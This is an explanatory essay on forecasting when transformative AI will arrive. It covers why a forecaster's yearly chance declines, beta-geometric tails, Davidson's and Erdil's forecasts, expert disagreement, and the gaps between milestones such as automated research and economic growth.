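In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that people should expect this kind of growth to slow by default. Erdil estimated that AI would be earning about $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays in wages for remote work, by the time it had automated all of that work. If the chip designer Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

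Erdil didn't think it would. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's annualized revenue had also been rising by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. He assumed the growth rate would drop by about 30% with each doubling. He put the chance of full automation of remote work within 10 years at 30%, and his median was 20 years. A separate estimate of when the world could afford enough chips to match all human brains supported the later date.

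Erdil's forecast has a late median even though the yearly chance barely falls. His figures imply about 3.5% a year in the first decade and 3.3% in the second. If the slowdown starts right away, the yearly chance is low from the beginning instead of peaking and then falling.

A reader on LessWrong answered Erdil with a different extrapolation. AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that revenue was tripling annually. If they captured a tenth of the value they created, annual revenue of $2 trillion would correspond to full automation of remote work. On this trend, they would reach that figure in late 2029. The reader gave the trend only about a 30% chance of continuing until then, but still put 65 to 70% on full automation within ten years. Like Todd, the reader assigned a higher yearly chance to the next few years because scaling would probably slow around 2029.

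AI revenue has so far grown much faster than Erdil's argument would suggest. The slower growth behind SemiAnalysis's November forecast may be the start of the slowdown he predicted, but with revenue already at a much higher level.

There is also some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can't check this finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

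Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't get much bigger (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, in Chinese). Erdil doubted this in 2025 because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code, and more AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for experiments. He gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled. The LessWrong reader agreed that research is hard to automate, but expected AI companies to automate their own research first because they have the most data and expertise for it.

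Good news about AI revenue or research speed should mostly raise a forecaster's near-term chance of transformative AI. It may not do much for the yearly chance after 2030, because that chance only applies if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. If AI were earning trillions of dollars and doing its own research by 2030, it would probably have become transformative already. In most of the remaining cases, revenue disappointed investors and AI helped researchers less than they had hoped. Todd describes such a case, in which AI automates all the well-defined tasks and its revenue stops growing. Free models then catch up with the best paid ones, and companies struggle to fund the next expansion.

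### How far would the yearly chance fall?

One simple way to estimate how much the yearly chance should fall when inputs grow more slowly is to use "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much effective compute transformative AI needs, and gives each further tenfold increase the same chance of being enough if the earlier ones weren't. The yearly chance then depends on how many tenfold increases happen each year.

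By Todd's figures, training compute has recently grown fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown twelvefold a year. The table applies this rule to the earlier example of a forecaster who gives a 30% chance by the end of 2031, with a yearly chance of 7.9% in 2031.

| From January 2032 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 12 times | 7.9% | February 2036 |
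| Compute grows 1.56 times, efficiency still 3 times | 4.7 times | 5.0% | August 2038 |
| Compute and efficiency each grow 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 2.6% | July 2044 |
| The original example | 1.6 times | 1.5% | April 2054 |

The slowdown in chip production moves the median by only two and a half years. A severe slowdown in both inputs moves it to 2044. Slower inputs alone would give a median of 2054 only if effective compute grew by just 60% a year, which is about what Todd's chip forecast would provide if algorithms stopped improving. A forecaster with a median that late probably has another reason, such as suspecting that current methods will never be enough for transformative AI.

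Todd's estimates of the slowdown have become less drastic. In 2025 he wrote that if compute and efficiency each grew 50% a year, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years, up from two and a half. That seems too long, because the two together would multiply by 2.25 each year, and the improvement would take about seven years. In his 2026 version, he wrote that progress that once took two years might take five to seven if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed dramatically.

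The median also depends heavily on how suddenly the yearly chance drops. In the original example, it falls from 7.9% to 1.5% in a single step in January 2032. If it fell in equal yearly steps and reached 1.5% in 2036, the median would be in mid-2045 instead of 2054. If it fell more slowly and reached 1.5% in 2041, the median would be in September 2037. A few extra years with a fairly high yearly chance add most of the 20 percentage points still needed after 2031 to reach 50%.

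The yearly chance seems more likely to fall gradually than suddenly. Todd expects a gradual decline, and he reports that compute growth also slows gradually in the AI Futures Project's detailed model. Uncertainty about the date smooths the decline further. A forecaster who expects a sudden drop but doesn't know whether it will come in 2028 or 2035 should average over the possible dates, and that average falls gradually.

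A war over Taiwan could make the yearly chance fall more sharply, since it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of AI chips. But Todd thinks production could resume elsewhere within a couple of years, so the chance might recover.

In October 2026 Todd replaced his two scenarios with three. Assuming no major pause in AI development, he gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gives 30% to a medium scenario, in which progress starts to slow around 2029 but AI still has those effects before 2036. The other 30% covers all remaining outcomes, including a long scenario in which the world looks fairly normal for decades. If the fast scenario covers the period to the end of 2029, his yearly chance averages about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. His median is then around 2031.

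He also puts the chance of AGI (a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans) by 2035 above 50%. This is compatible with the 70% for his first two scenarios together, because the medium scenario includes cases where AI automates coding in the early 2030s but takes several more years to outperform human experts at nearly everything.

On these numbers, the slowdown is too late and too mild to delay Todd's median by much, and it mainly affects the last 30% of the probability. But he warns that his percentages can move by 25 points from day to day. If he moved 25 points from the fast scenario to the long one, the chance by the end of 2035 would fall to 45%. His median would then depend on the yearly chance in the long scenario, and could be decades away.

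## How does doubt about the right model lengthen the tail?

A forecaster's yearly chance of transformative AI can fall even if the supply of money, chips and researchers keeps growing as fast as ever. Nobody knows how hard transformative AI is to build. If it is easy, it will probably arrive soon, so each year without it is evidence that it is hard. A forecaster who averages over easy and hard cases will therefore give a lower yearly chance for 2040 than for 2027 if it still hasn't arrived by then.

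### An easy case and a hard case

Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the problem is easy, in which case transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year. Otherwise the problem is hard, and the chance is 1% each year. The forecaster's overall chance for 2027 is the weighted average, 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1%, or 8.6%.

Suppose that five years pass without transformative AI. The chance of this was 33% in the easy case (0.8 to the power 5) and 95% in the hard case. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 13 percentage points for the problem being easy and this happening, and 57 for the problem being hard and this happening. The chance that the problem is easy has therefore fallen to 13 / 70, or 19%, which lowers the average yearly chance.

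| If it has not happened by January | Chance that the problem is easy | Yearly chance | Cumulative probability of earlier arrival, as seen from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 8.6% | 0% |
| 2032 | 19% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 2037 | 7% | 2.4% | 41% |
| 2047 | 1% | 1.2% | 50% |

This forecaster sees a 30% chance of transformative AI in the first five years and has a median in early 2046. With the same 30% chance, a severe slowdown in both compute and algorithms led to a median of 2044, so doubt about how difficult transformative AI is can delay the median at least as much as such a slowdown.

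If several groups of items each have a constant failure rate, and the rates differ, the failure rate of the whole collection declines over time. Statisticians have known this for decades, and Frank Proschan gave a well-known example in 1963. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, notes that people sometimes see the result as a paradox. The rate declines because weak items fail first, leaving a growing share of strong ones. For a forecaster, the items are possible worlds, and the ones in which AI is easy to build drop out first.

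*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that a forecaster's average yearly chance can fall even if the yearly chance is rising in every possible world, as long as the forecaster is unsure how large it is. Suppose both chances above grow by 3% each year, so that 20% becomes 20.6% and 1% becomes 1.03%. After ten years, both are about a third higher, but the forecaster's average has dropped from 8.6% to 2.7%. It keeps falling until about 2044, when nearly all the remaining probability is on the hard case, and then starts to rise.

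### A whole range of possible yearly chances

There is usually no reason to consider only two yearly chances. A *beta distribution* spreads the probability over every yearly chance from 0 to 100%, and averaging over it produces what statisticians call a *beta-geometric distribution* of waiting times. In one simple version, the chance that n years pass without the event is

25 / (25 + n)

The forecaster behind this formula thinks low yearly chances are more likely than high ones (the probability density of a yearly chance p is proportional to (1 − p)²⁴). The average yearly chance is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. A useful comparison is a forecaster who is certain that the yearly chance is 3.8%.

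| | Certain of 3.8% a year | Unsure, but 3.8% on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 18% | 17% |
| Median wait | 18 years | 25 years |
| Wait until the probability reaches 90% | 59 years | 225 years |
| Mean wait | 26 years | infinite |

The two people nearly agree about the next five years, but the unsure one has a tail almost four times as long. That person's mean wait is infinite, even though they are certain the event will happen eventually. The mean is the sum, over every n, of the chance of waiting longer than n years. Here that chance is 25 / (25 + n), which shrinks so slowly that the sum grows without limit.

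Researchers who study how people value delayed rewards use a continuous version of the same formula. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* cites Sozou's result that if someone doesn't know the rate at which promised rewards get lost, averaging over the possible rates can give a reward a chance of exactly 1 / (1 + kt) of surviving to time t. With k = 1/25, this is the curve above.

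Smooth doubt of this kind lengthens the tail much more than it delays the median. If the forecaster puts 30% on the first five years, the 25 in the formula becomes 11.7 and the median is 2038, compared with 2036 for a constant yearly chance with the same near-term share. The probability reaches 90% in 2132, compared with 2059 for the constant chance. So a forecaster with 30% in five years and a median in the late 2040s or 2050s needs doubt that is split between distinct cases, as in the two-case example, where the problem is either fairly easy or very hard.

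### Davidson's forecast from failure alone

Tom Davidson used beta-geometric distributions in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone isolated since AI research began in 1956 who has heard only how much effort goes into the field and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He asked what this person should believe about AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

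Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first attempt. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, which is far too high.

He replaced the 50% with a judgment based on other cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 300, the chance of n years without AGI is 299 / (299 + n). After 64 years without AGI, the chance of reaching it in the next 16 is then about 4%.

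Calendar years may be the wrong unit to count, though, because researchers put in much more effort in some years than in others. Davidson therefore also counted percentage increases in total research effort and in compute. Because both were growing quickly, his central assumptions gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted compute. For his overall forecast, he initially gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted these weights according to how surprising the failure to build AGI so far would be under each view.

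The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. His central numbers work out to a yearly chance of about 0.5% until 2036 and 0.2% for the rest of the century. The yearly chance drops partly because he averaged over easy and hard cases, and partly because he expected research inputs to grow unusually fast in the 2020s.

Davidson's report is now mostly of historical interest as a forecast, because it deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He meant it as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and a great deal has arrived since 2021. But he also concluded that past failure alone can't justify near-certainty that AGI is far off, and that still holds. In his framework, a chance below about 5% by 2036 had to come mainly from thinking, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands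 of years.

Davidson also tried versions that require several separate achievements, which lowers the probability in the first decades of research. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a related distribution in which the number of breakthroughs needed is unknown, and fits it to forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Metaculus. Maresca counts any arrival after 60 years as "never" to keep the computation manageable, so the model has no far tail.

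### Bad luck or ignorance?

Luck could also spread out the dates. Even someone who knew exactly how hard the problem was wouldn't know when researchers would have the right ideas. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so make progress faster and faster. In the paper's model, each idea arrives at a random time and multiplies AI capability by a fixed factor, and ideas arrive faster as capability grows. The explosion time is when capability becomes infinite, which means that the model no longer applies.

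They started with capability doubling roughly every 4.5 months and changed only the size of the ideas.

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Mean explosion time | 5% to 95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost 0% |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

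The date is quite predictable if progress consists of many small ideas, because short and long waits between ideas average out. With a few large ideas, the date depends mostly on the first few waits, so the distribution is wide with a long right tail. Large ideas also raise the chance of a very early explosion, though this depends on how the model holds the starting speed fixed.

Even with tenfold ideas, there is only a 5% chance of waiting more than about five years. The tail becomes much longer when Li and colleagues treat the strength of the feedback as uncertain. That strength depends on r, the returns to extra research labour relative to how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The explosion happens only if r is above 1. They used a published 90% interval for r of about 0.73 to 2.09, which gave a 74% chance that r is above 1.

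If r is above 1, the median wait is still only 17 months. But there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten, even without any randomness in when ideas arrive. The mean is infinite because r might be only just above 1, in which case the explosion takes extremely long to build up. The chance of waiting longer than t eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, just as it does with 25 / (25 + n). In this model, uncertainty about r adds far more to the far tail than randomness in when ideas arrive.

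The model has no real-world measure for the size of an idea, and Li and colleagues say that their numbers aren't forecasts of AI development. But their results show why a forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research could still give a forecast with a long tail.

### Three forecasters in 2023

Forecasters can doubt the whole model as well as the numbers in it. *AI Timelines*, which Oliver Habryka published in November 2023, is a three-hour written dialogue between Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. They each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

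Kokotajlo and Cotra both used a model that predicts AI progress from growth in compute and better algorithms. Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and decide that this kind of model had captured most of what mattered. If the model was right, his forecast would be close to Cotra's. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to transformative AI and expected a much longer wait.

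He put a third of his probability more than 75 years away and a fifth more than 175 years away. He said these were only the odds he would accept, based on intuition, but they closely fit the beta-geometric formula. With his median of 40 years replacing the 25, the formula becomes 40 / (40 + n), which gives 35% beyond 75 years and 19% beyond 175.

Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 300 or 3. Arguments from model doubt are weak here, because thinking that a model may be wrong doesn't tell a forecaster what to believe if it is. Erdil accepted that he had to choose a timescale, and chose one that seemed reasonable for a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

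Cotra thought 50% was too low for the compute view, since that view covers many routes to powerful AI. Erdil replied that he could easily be missing something important, even if any particular omission was unlikely. His example was an argument in Cotra's 2020 report that he had considered solid until he noticed that it lacked a correction. The correction turned out not to matter, but he hadn't known that when he accepted the argument.

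They also disagreed about which way doubt should move a forecast. Cotra pointed out that almost any complication would lengthen a four-year forecast, because there is little room to shorten it. Kokotajlo agreed that people underestimate how long a plan will take when they imagine it step by step, and he had already doubled the time in his fastest scenarios to allow for this. But he didn't think the same correction applied to a forecast that extends a measured trend, and he found it very implausible that he should add 15 years to his median.

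### Should expert disagreement widen a forecast?

Toby Ord uses these three forecasts in his Forethought essay to argue that everyone should have a broad distribution. If well-informed people have disagreed for years, someone who gives a narrow range must think that their *epistemic peers* (people as well placed to judge as they are) are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Yet almost by definition, a peer sees it more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all of their evidence. Ord adds that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. The three curves from 2023 overlap a lot despite their different medians, and he suggests that simply averaging them would be a reasonable way to forecast.

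The formula shows roughly what this average looks like if each forecaster's own median replaces the 25. It fits Erdil's numbers well, but it is only a substitute for the curves the other two drew.

| Forecast, counted from 2023 | Within five years | Median | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 56% | 4 years | 36 years |
| Cotra | 28% | 13 years | 117 years |
| Erdil | 11% | 40 years | 360 years |
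| Equal average of the three | 31% | 13 years | 160 years |

The average gives a large chance of the event soon, mostly because of Kokotajlo's forecast, and has a long tail, mostly because of Erdil's. As in any such mixture, the yearly chance declines as time passes without the event. After ten years without it, the weight on Erdil's forecast would rise from a third to about 48%, and the weight on Kokotajlo's would fall to 17%.

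Averaging the three forecasts treats the forecasters as equally reliable, and it isn't clear that they are. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra named Kokotajlo as one of a few people who in 2020 had more accurate views than she did about how developers would build transformative AI and how quickly AI would progress. Later events also counted against Erdil's typical scenario. He had guessed that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it reached that level in less than two. He expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year after ten years, but one reviewer noted in early 2025 that OpenAI's revenue was on course to reach this in 2026. Neither development settles when AI will replace remote workers, but both are evidence about whose model works better.

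The three forecasts aren't independent. Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on closely related models, so a mistake in those models would affect both forecasts. The average also depends on who took part. Adding a second person with Erdil's views would move the median from 13 years to about 18, while adding one with Kokotajlo's views would move it to 9. The distribution should still be broad after either change, but there is no special reason to weight the forecasts equally.

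Averaging can also give too little weight to people who know more. By early 2025 Cotra's forecast had become much shorter, mainly because AI agents were improving almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks lasting a few hours. She wrote that she now deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they understood the arguments as well as she did and had much more experience of using frontier AI. She gave less weight to AI company employees, even though they had the most experience, because she found their reasoning less rigorous and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025.

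Cotra's approach seems better than equal weights if a forecaster can tell who the better judges are, but that is hard. She noted that AI agents were far more useful to programmers than to everyone else, and that she had once again overestimated how much other people would use them. Engineers who work with AI all day may know its abilities best and still misjudge how easily those abilities transfer to other jobs. Ord's argument is strongest here, because the forecaster has to choose between kinds of expertise without being an expert in most of them.

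Humility could also become a way to avoid evidence, if someone answers every new result by saying that experts disagree and leaves their forecast unchanged. Ord rejects one version of this, in which a government minister hears that the range is wide and picks whichever date is most convenient. He compares it to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

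A better test is whether a doubtful forecaster can say what would change their mind. Erdil said in 2023 that his forecast would move closer to Cotra's if an AI system learned to play an unfamiliar type of video game decently after about an hour. He has since shortened his forecast without seeing that demonstration. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, he put the automation of remote jobs 30 years away instead of 40, mainly because AI revenue had grown faster than he expected. By April 2025, his median was 20 years.

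People who expect slow progress should also account for doubt about their own model. Suppose a sceptic's model gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving within five years, but the sceptic thinks there is a 25% chance that a colleague who says 50% has the better model. The sceptic's overall forecast should then be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 50%, or 14%.

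## Why does one forecaster give different years for different milestones?

One person can give dates many years apart by forecasting more than one event. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher there, gave two medians. He put AI with the abilities needed to make the economy grow by 30% a year 10 to 15 years away, but the growth itself 20 years or more away.

A later milestone can have a later median because it takes time to arrive after the earlier one, or because it may never arrive. People tend to call both a "gap", but the two change a forecast very differently.

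### The ladder of milestones

The table lists six common milestones in roughly the order forecasters expect them. The first three definitions come from the AI Futures Project.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, so the company no longer needs human researchers |
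| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Automation of remote work | AI does the jobs that people can do entirely from a computer |
| 30% yearly growth | The economy grows fast enough to double in less than three years |
| Full automation of labour | AI and robots do all the work that people do now, including physical work |

Only two of the links between these milestones are true by definition. Full automation of labour includes automation of remote work, and in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder. A forecaster must therefore give an Automated Coder at least as high a chance of arriving by any date as a Superhuman AI Researcher, so its median year can't be later.

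Top-Expert-Dominating AI nearly implies a Superhuman AI Researcher, because its definition covers "virtually all" cognitive tasks and AI research is one. But "virtually all" allows exceptions, and the compute budgets differ. The Superhuman AI Researcher has to run on 1% of its company's compute, while the Top-Expert-Dominating AI may use half of all the AI compute in the US to do a tenth of the country's remote jobs. A system could therefore qualify as Top-Expert-Dominating AI but need too much compute to qualify as a Superhuman AI Researcher.

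The test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also measures only capability. The system must be able to automate 95% of US remote jobs, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, but nobody has to have used it to do so. A forecast for the automation of remote work may refer to this capability or to AI actually doing the jobs, and the two dates could be many years apart.

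30% growth and full automation of labour could each happen without the other. An economy might grow that fast while people still do some of the work. It might also grow more slowly than that after AI has taken over every job, if something other than labour is scarce.

### Later, or perhaps never

Barnett gave a later date for 30% growth because he was unsure that it would follow from advanced AI. Even if AI were as good as humans at everything and cheap to run, he was only 70 to 80% sure that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year. He said this uncertainty made his median for 30% growth almost misleading.

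Call the chance that the second milestone ever follows the first its *follow-through*, q. If growth can't happen without the capability, and starts immediately in the cases where it happens at all, then

chance of growth by a date = q × chance of the capability by that date

The median year for growth is when the chance of growth reaches 50%. By then, the chance of the capability must have reached 50% divided by the follow-through, which is the chance that the capability leads to growth. With a follow-through of 75%, that is 67%.

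Suppose the forecaster's numbers in the running example are for the capability, with a 30% chance by the end of 2031, a yearly chance of 1.5% after that, and a median in April 2054. To get from 30% to 67%, the capability has to arrive in just over half of the cases where it hasn't arrived by the end of 2031. At 1.5% a year, that takes 49 years, so the median for growth is in early 2081, about 27 years after the median for the capability.

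| When growth follows the capability | Chance of growth by the end of 2031 | Median for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Always, immediately | 30% | April 2054 |
| Always, after 3 years | 12% | April 2057 |
| 90% of the time, immediately | 27% | January 2062 |
| 75% of the time, immediately | 22.5% | February 2081 |
| 75% of the time, after 3 years | 9% | February 2084 |
| 60% of the time, immediately | 18% | December 2126 |
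| 50% of the time or less | 15% or less | none |

A three-year delay between the capability and growth removes more than half of the near-term share but moves the median by only three years. A 25% chance that growth never follows moves the median by 27 years, while removing only a quarter of the near-term share. So if someone's median is much later for growth than for the capability, but their near-term share is only slightly lower, they probably doubt that growth will follow rather than expect a long delay.

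If the follow-through is 50%, the chance of growth reaches 50% only once the capability is certain. If the follow-through is lower, growth has no median year, even for someone very bullish on AI. For example, someone who gives the capability a 90% chance by 2035 and a follow-through of 45% puts only about 40% on growth by that date, and that chance can never rise above 45%. The follow-through must be higher still if the capability might never arrive. If there is a 20% chance that it never does, the follow-through must be at least 62.5% for growth to have a median.

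Barnett's numbers roughly fit the rule. If his yearly chance for the capability was constant and his median was 12.5 years away, his cumulative probability would reach 67% after about 20 years. A follow-through of 80% would give about 18 years and one of 70% about 23. The same doubt about follow-through delays Barnett's median by 7 years and the running example's by 27, because his cumulative probability is still climbing steadily at the median, while the example's has almost stopped rising.

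Doubts about each step in a sequence compound, so a forecaster can be much less confident of the last step than of the first. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people worried about AI often make together: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Someone who gives the first claim 80%, and each later one 80% if the previous one holds, gives all three together 51%. That person thinks each step is likely, but 51% is only just enough to put their median year for the transformation that soon.

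### Patel, Erdil and Alexander

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel gave the years by which he would bet at 50/50 odds that AI would reach two milestones. He chose 2028 for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including asking people for missing invoices and submitting the form, as well as a good manager could in a week. He chose 2032 for AI that can learn on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work. For example, an AI video editor he had "hired" six months earlier would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

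Patel separated these milestones because he thought the AI of 2025 had no good way to learn from feedback. He compared using it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped then, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He therefore expected the 2032 milestone to be the one that changed the economy. Once AIs could learn on the job, they could also pool what every copy had learned, and he thought this might produce something like a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms.

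Kokotajlo replied that they disagreed only about the later date. He expected AI to outdo human programmers by early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's tax milestone, but he put learning on the job at the end of 2028. He argued that AI would by then be speeding up AI research, so an innovation that feels four years away would arrive later the same year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI companies to fully automate their research before AI could learn as efficiently as the best humans do. If he is right, companies could automate research without first reaching Patel's 2032 milestone. Patel has since moved most of the way to Kokotajlo's position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

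Erdil's dates from 2025 are harder to interpret. In the conversation with Barnett, he gave about 30 years for AI that could do any job that could in principle be done remotely, and about 35 years for economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. The five-year difference is small for someone with such a late median, partly because 5% is a much lower threshold than 30%. But in April 2025, Erdil gave 20 years for full automation of remote work. The same month, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* introduced him and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu as having timelines of 2045 or later, which is 20 years or more, rather than the 30 in the title.

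The definitions may explain some of this. "Any job that could in principle be done remotely" includes jobs that people now do in an office, so it is a somewhat harder target. The difference between 20 and 30 years is also smaller than it sounds. If the yearly chance is constant, someone with a median of 30 years gives a 37% chance within 20 years, while someone with a median of 20 gives 50%. A careful person's estimate could easily change by those 13 percentage points between two conversations.

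Scott Alexander gives the most complete set of forecasts in his post on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and forecasts how long after AGI several other milestones will arrive.

| What happens after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
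| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI could, with its own labs and factories, advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander left out the 75% figure for jobs because he expects other changes to have made the question obsolete by then.

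The row on technology has the same shape as the running example, with a 25% chance within two years and a 25% chance of more than 50 years. The yearly chance averages about 13% for the first two years, 5% for the next eight and 1.7% for the following forty. He thinks the gap could be short mainly because AI may rapidly improve itself. He also thinks it could be long, because inventors may need many people to use one level of technology before they can find the next. If so, no amount of intelligence would fit a century of progress into one year.

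Medians for successive stages don't generally add up. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and his median for the wait from AGI to AI doing half of knowledge work is ten years, but this doesn't necessarily make 2044 his median for the second milestone. If each wait had a constant yearly chance of ending and a median of 10 years, the median for the total would be about 24 years, because a long wait at either stage is enough to delay the total. A rough interpolation between his percentages gives only about a one-in-three chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2044 if the two waits are independent. The chance reaches 50% only if they are perfectly correlated, so that an early AGI always means fast adoption. Some correlation seems likely, as better AI should help with both, so the chance is probably in between.

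In Alexander's modal scenario, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. His percentages imply a much later median, so a reader who remembered only the scenario would overestimate his confidence in fast adoption.

He also says that superhuman AI comes first in most of the futures he imagines, because his median wait for it (4 years) is shorter than his median wait for adoption (10 years). The same rough interpolation gives a share of about two thirds. AI would then typically surpass human geniuses while most offices are still learning to use earlier AI.

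### Does automated research lead quickly to general ability?

The AI Futures Project expects the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to be short. In their November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues expected the first in 2027 and thought the second could well follow later that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a little less confident about 2027 but agrees that the step would be short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI, and so will quickly have AI that can do all digital work.

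Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that this link is what people with long timelines dispute. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which will take time to collect however good the researchers are. The main new evidence behind the November forecasts was METR's finding that AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli points out that this is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but doesn't show whether general ability will follow. He finds a bottleneck plausible for tasks without clear-cut answers, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

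He is right about what the evidence covers, and the AI Futures Project's description of its model supports him. The model mainly tracks AI's ability to do AI research, then converts this into general ability in a step the project calls "very rough". It has no separate term for data, and in effect assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thought that treating data properly would lengthen his timelines a bit.

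The group's forecasters have adjusted for some of this by hand, mostly by shortening the gap. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything) within a year, and 60% within three years, leaving 40% for a longer gap. He set the first two figures above his model's output because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

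Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, went further in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For each simulated future, he chose at random whether to limit the gap between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI to two years, five years, ten years or not at all. Three quarters of his simulations couldn't have a gap of more than ten years. He set these limits to allow for faster chip production, which is reasonable, but they also remove most of the long gaps that someone worried about data would want to keep. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum gap of six months, in case research has unavoidable steps that the model leaves out.

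AI research may be easier to automate than other work. In his November essay, Patel argues that it suits current AI unusually well because companies mostly care whether a new method measurably improves training, and AI is very good at persistently searching through well-defined options. He concludes that automated research is close, but his argument also suggests that fields where nobody can measure success so quickly will be harder for AI to master.

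Erdil and Barnett made a related argument in their podcast, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for humans are often hard for machines. If people differ hugely at a skill, evolution probably hasn't optimized it. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much compute and software progress to go from decent club player to world champion at chess, so humans must be far from the limit at chess. But nearly everyone can adapt a plan when circumstances change or assemble furniture from a kit. Evolution has probably optimized those abilities, so they should be harder for machines to match. Few people are good at AI research, so on this argument AI should master it well before the ordinary competence that most jobs require.

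Their examples of that missing competence are now out of date. In one, Anthropic's Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, and in another, an agent couldn't find the button for the next page. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. But METR has measured this mainly on coding tasks, so its results can't show how far the improvement extends to the rest of the economy.

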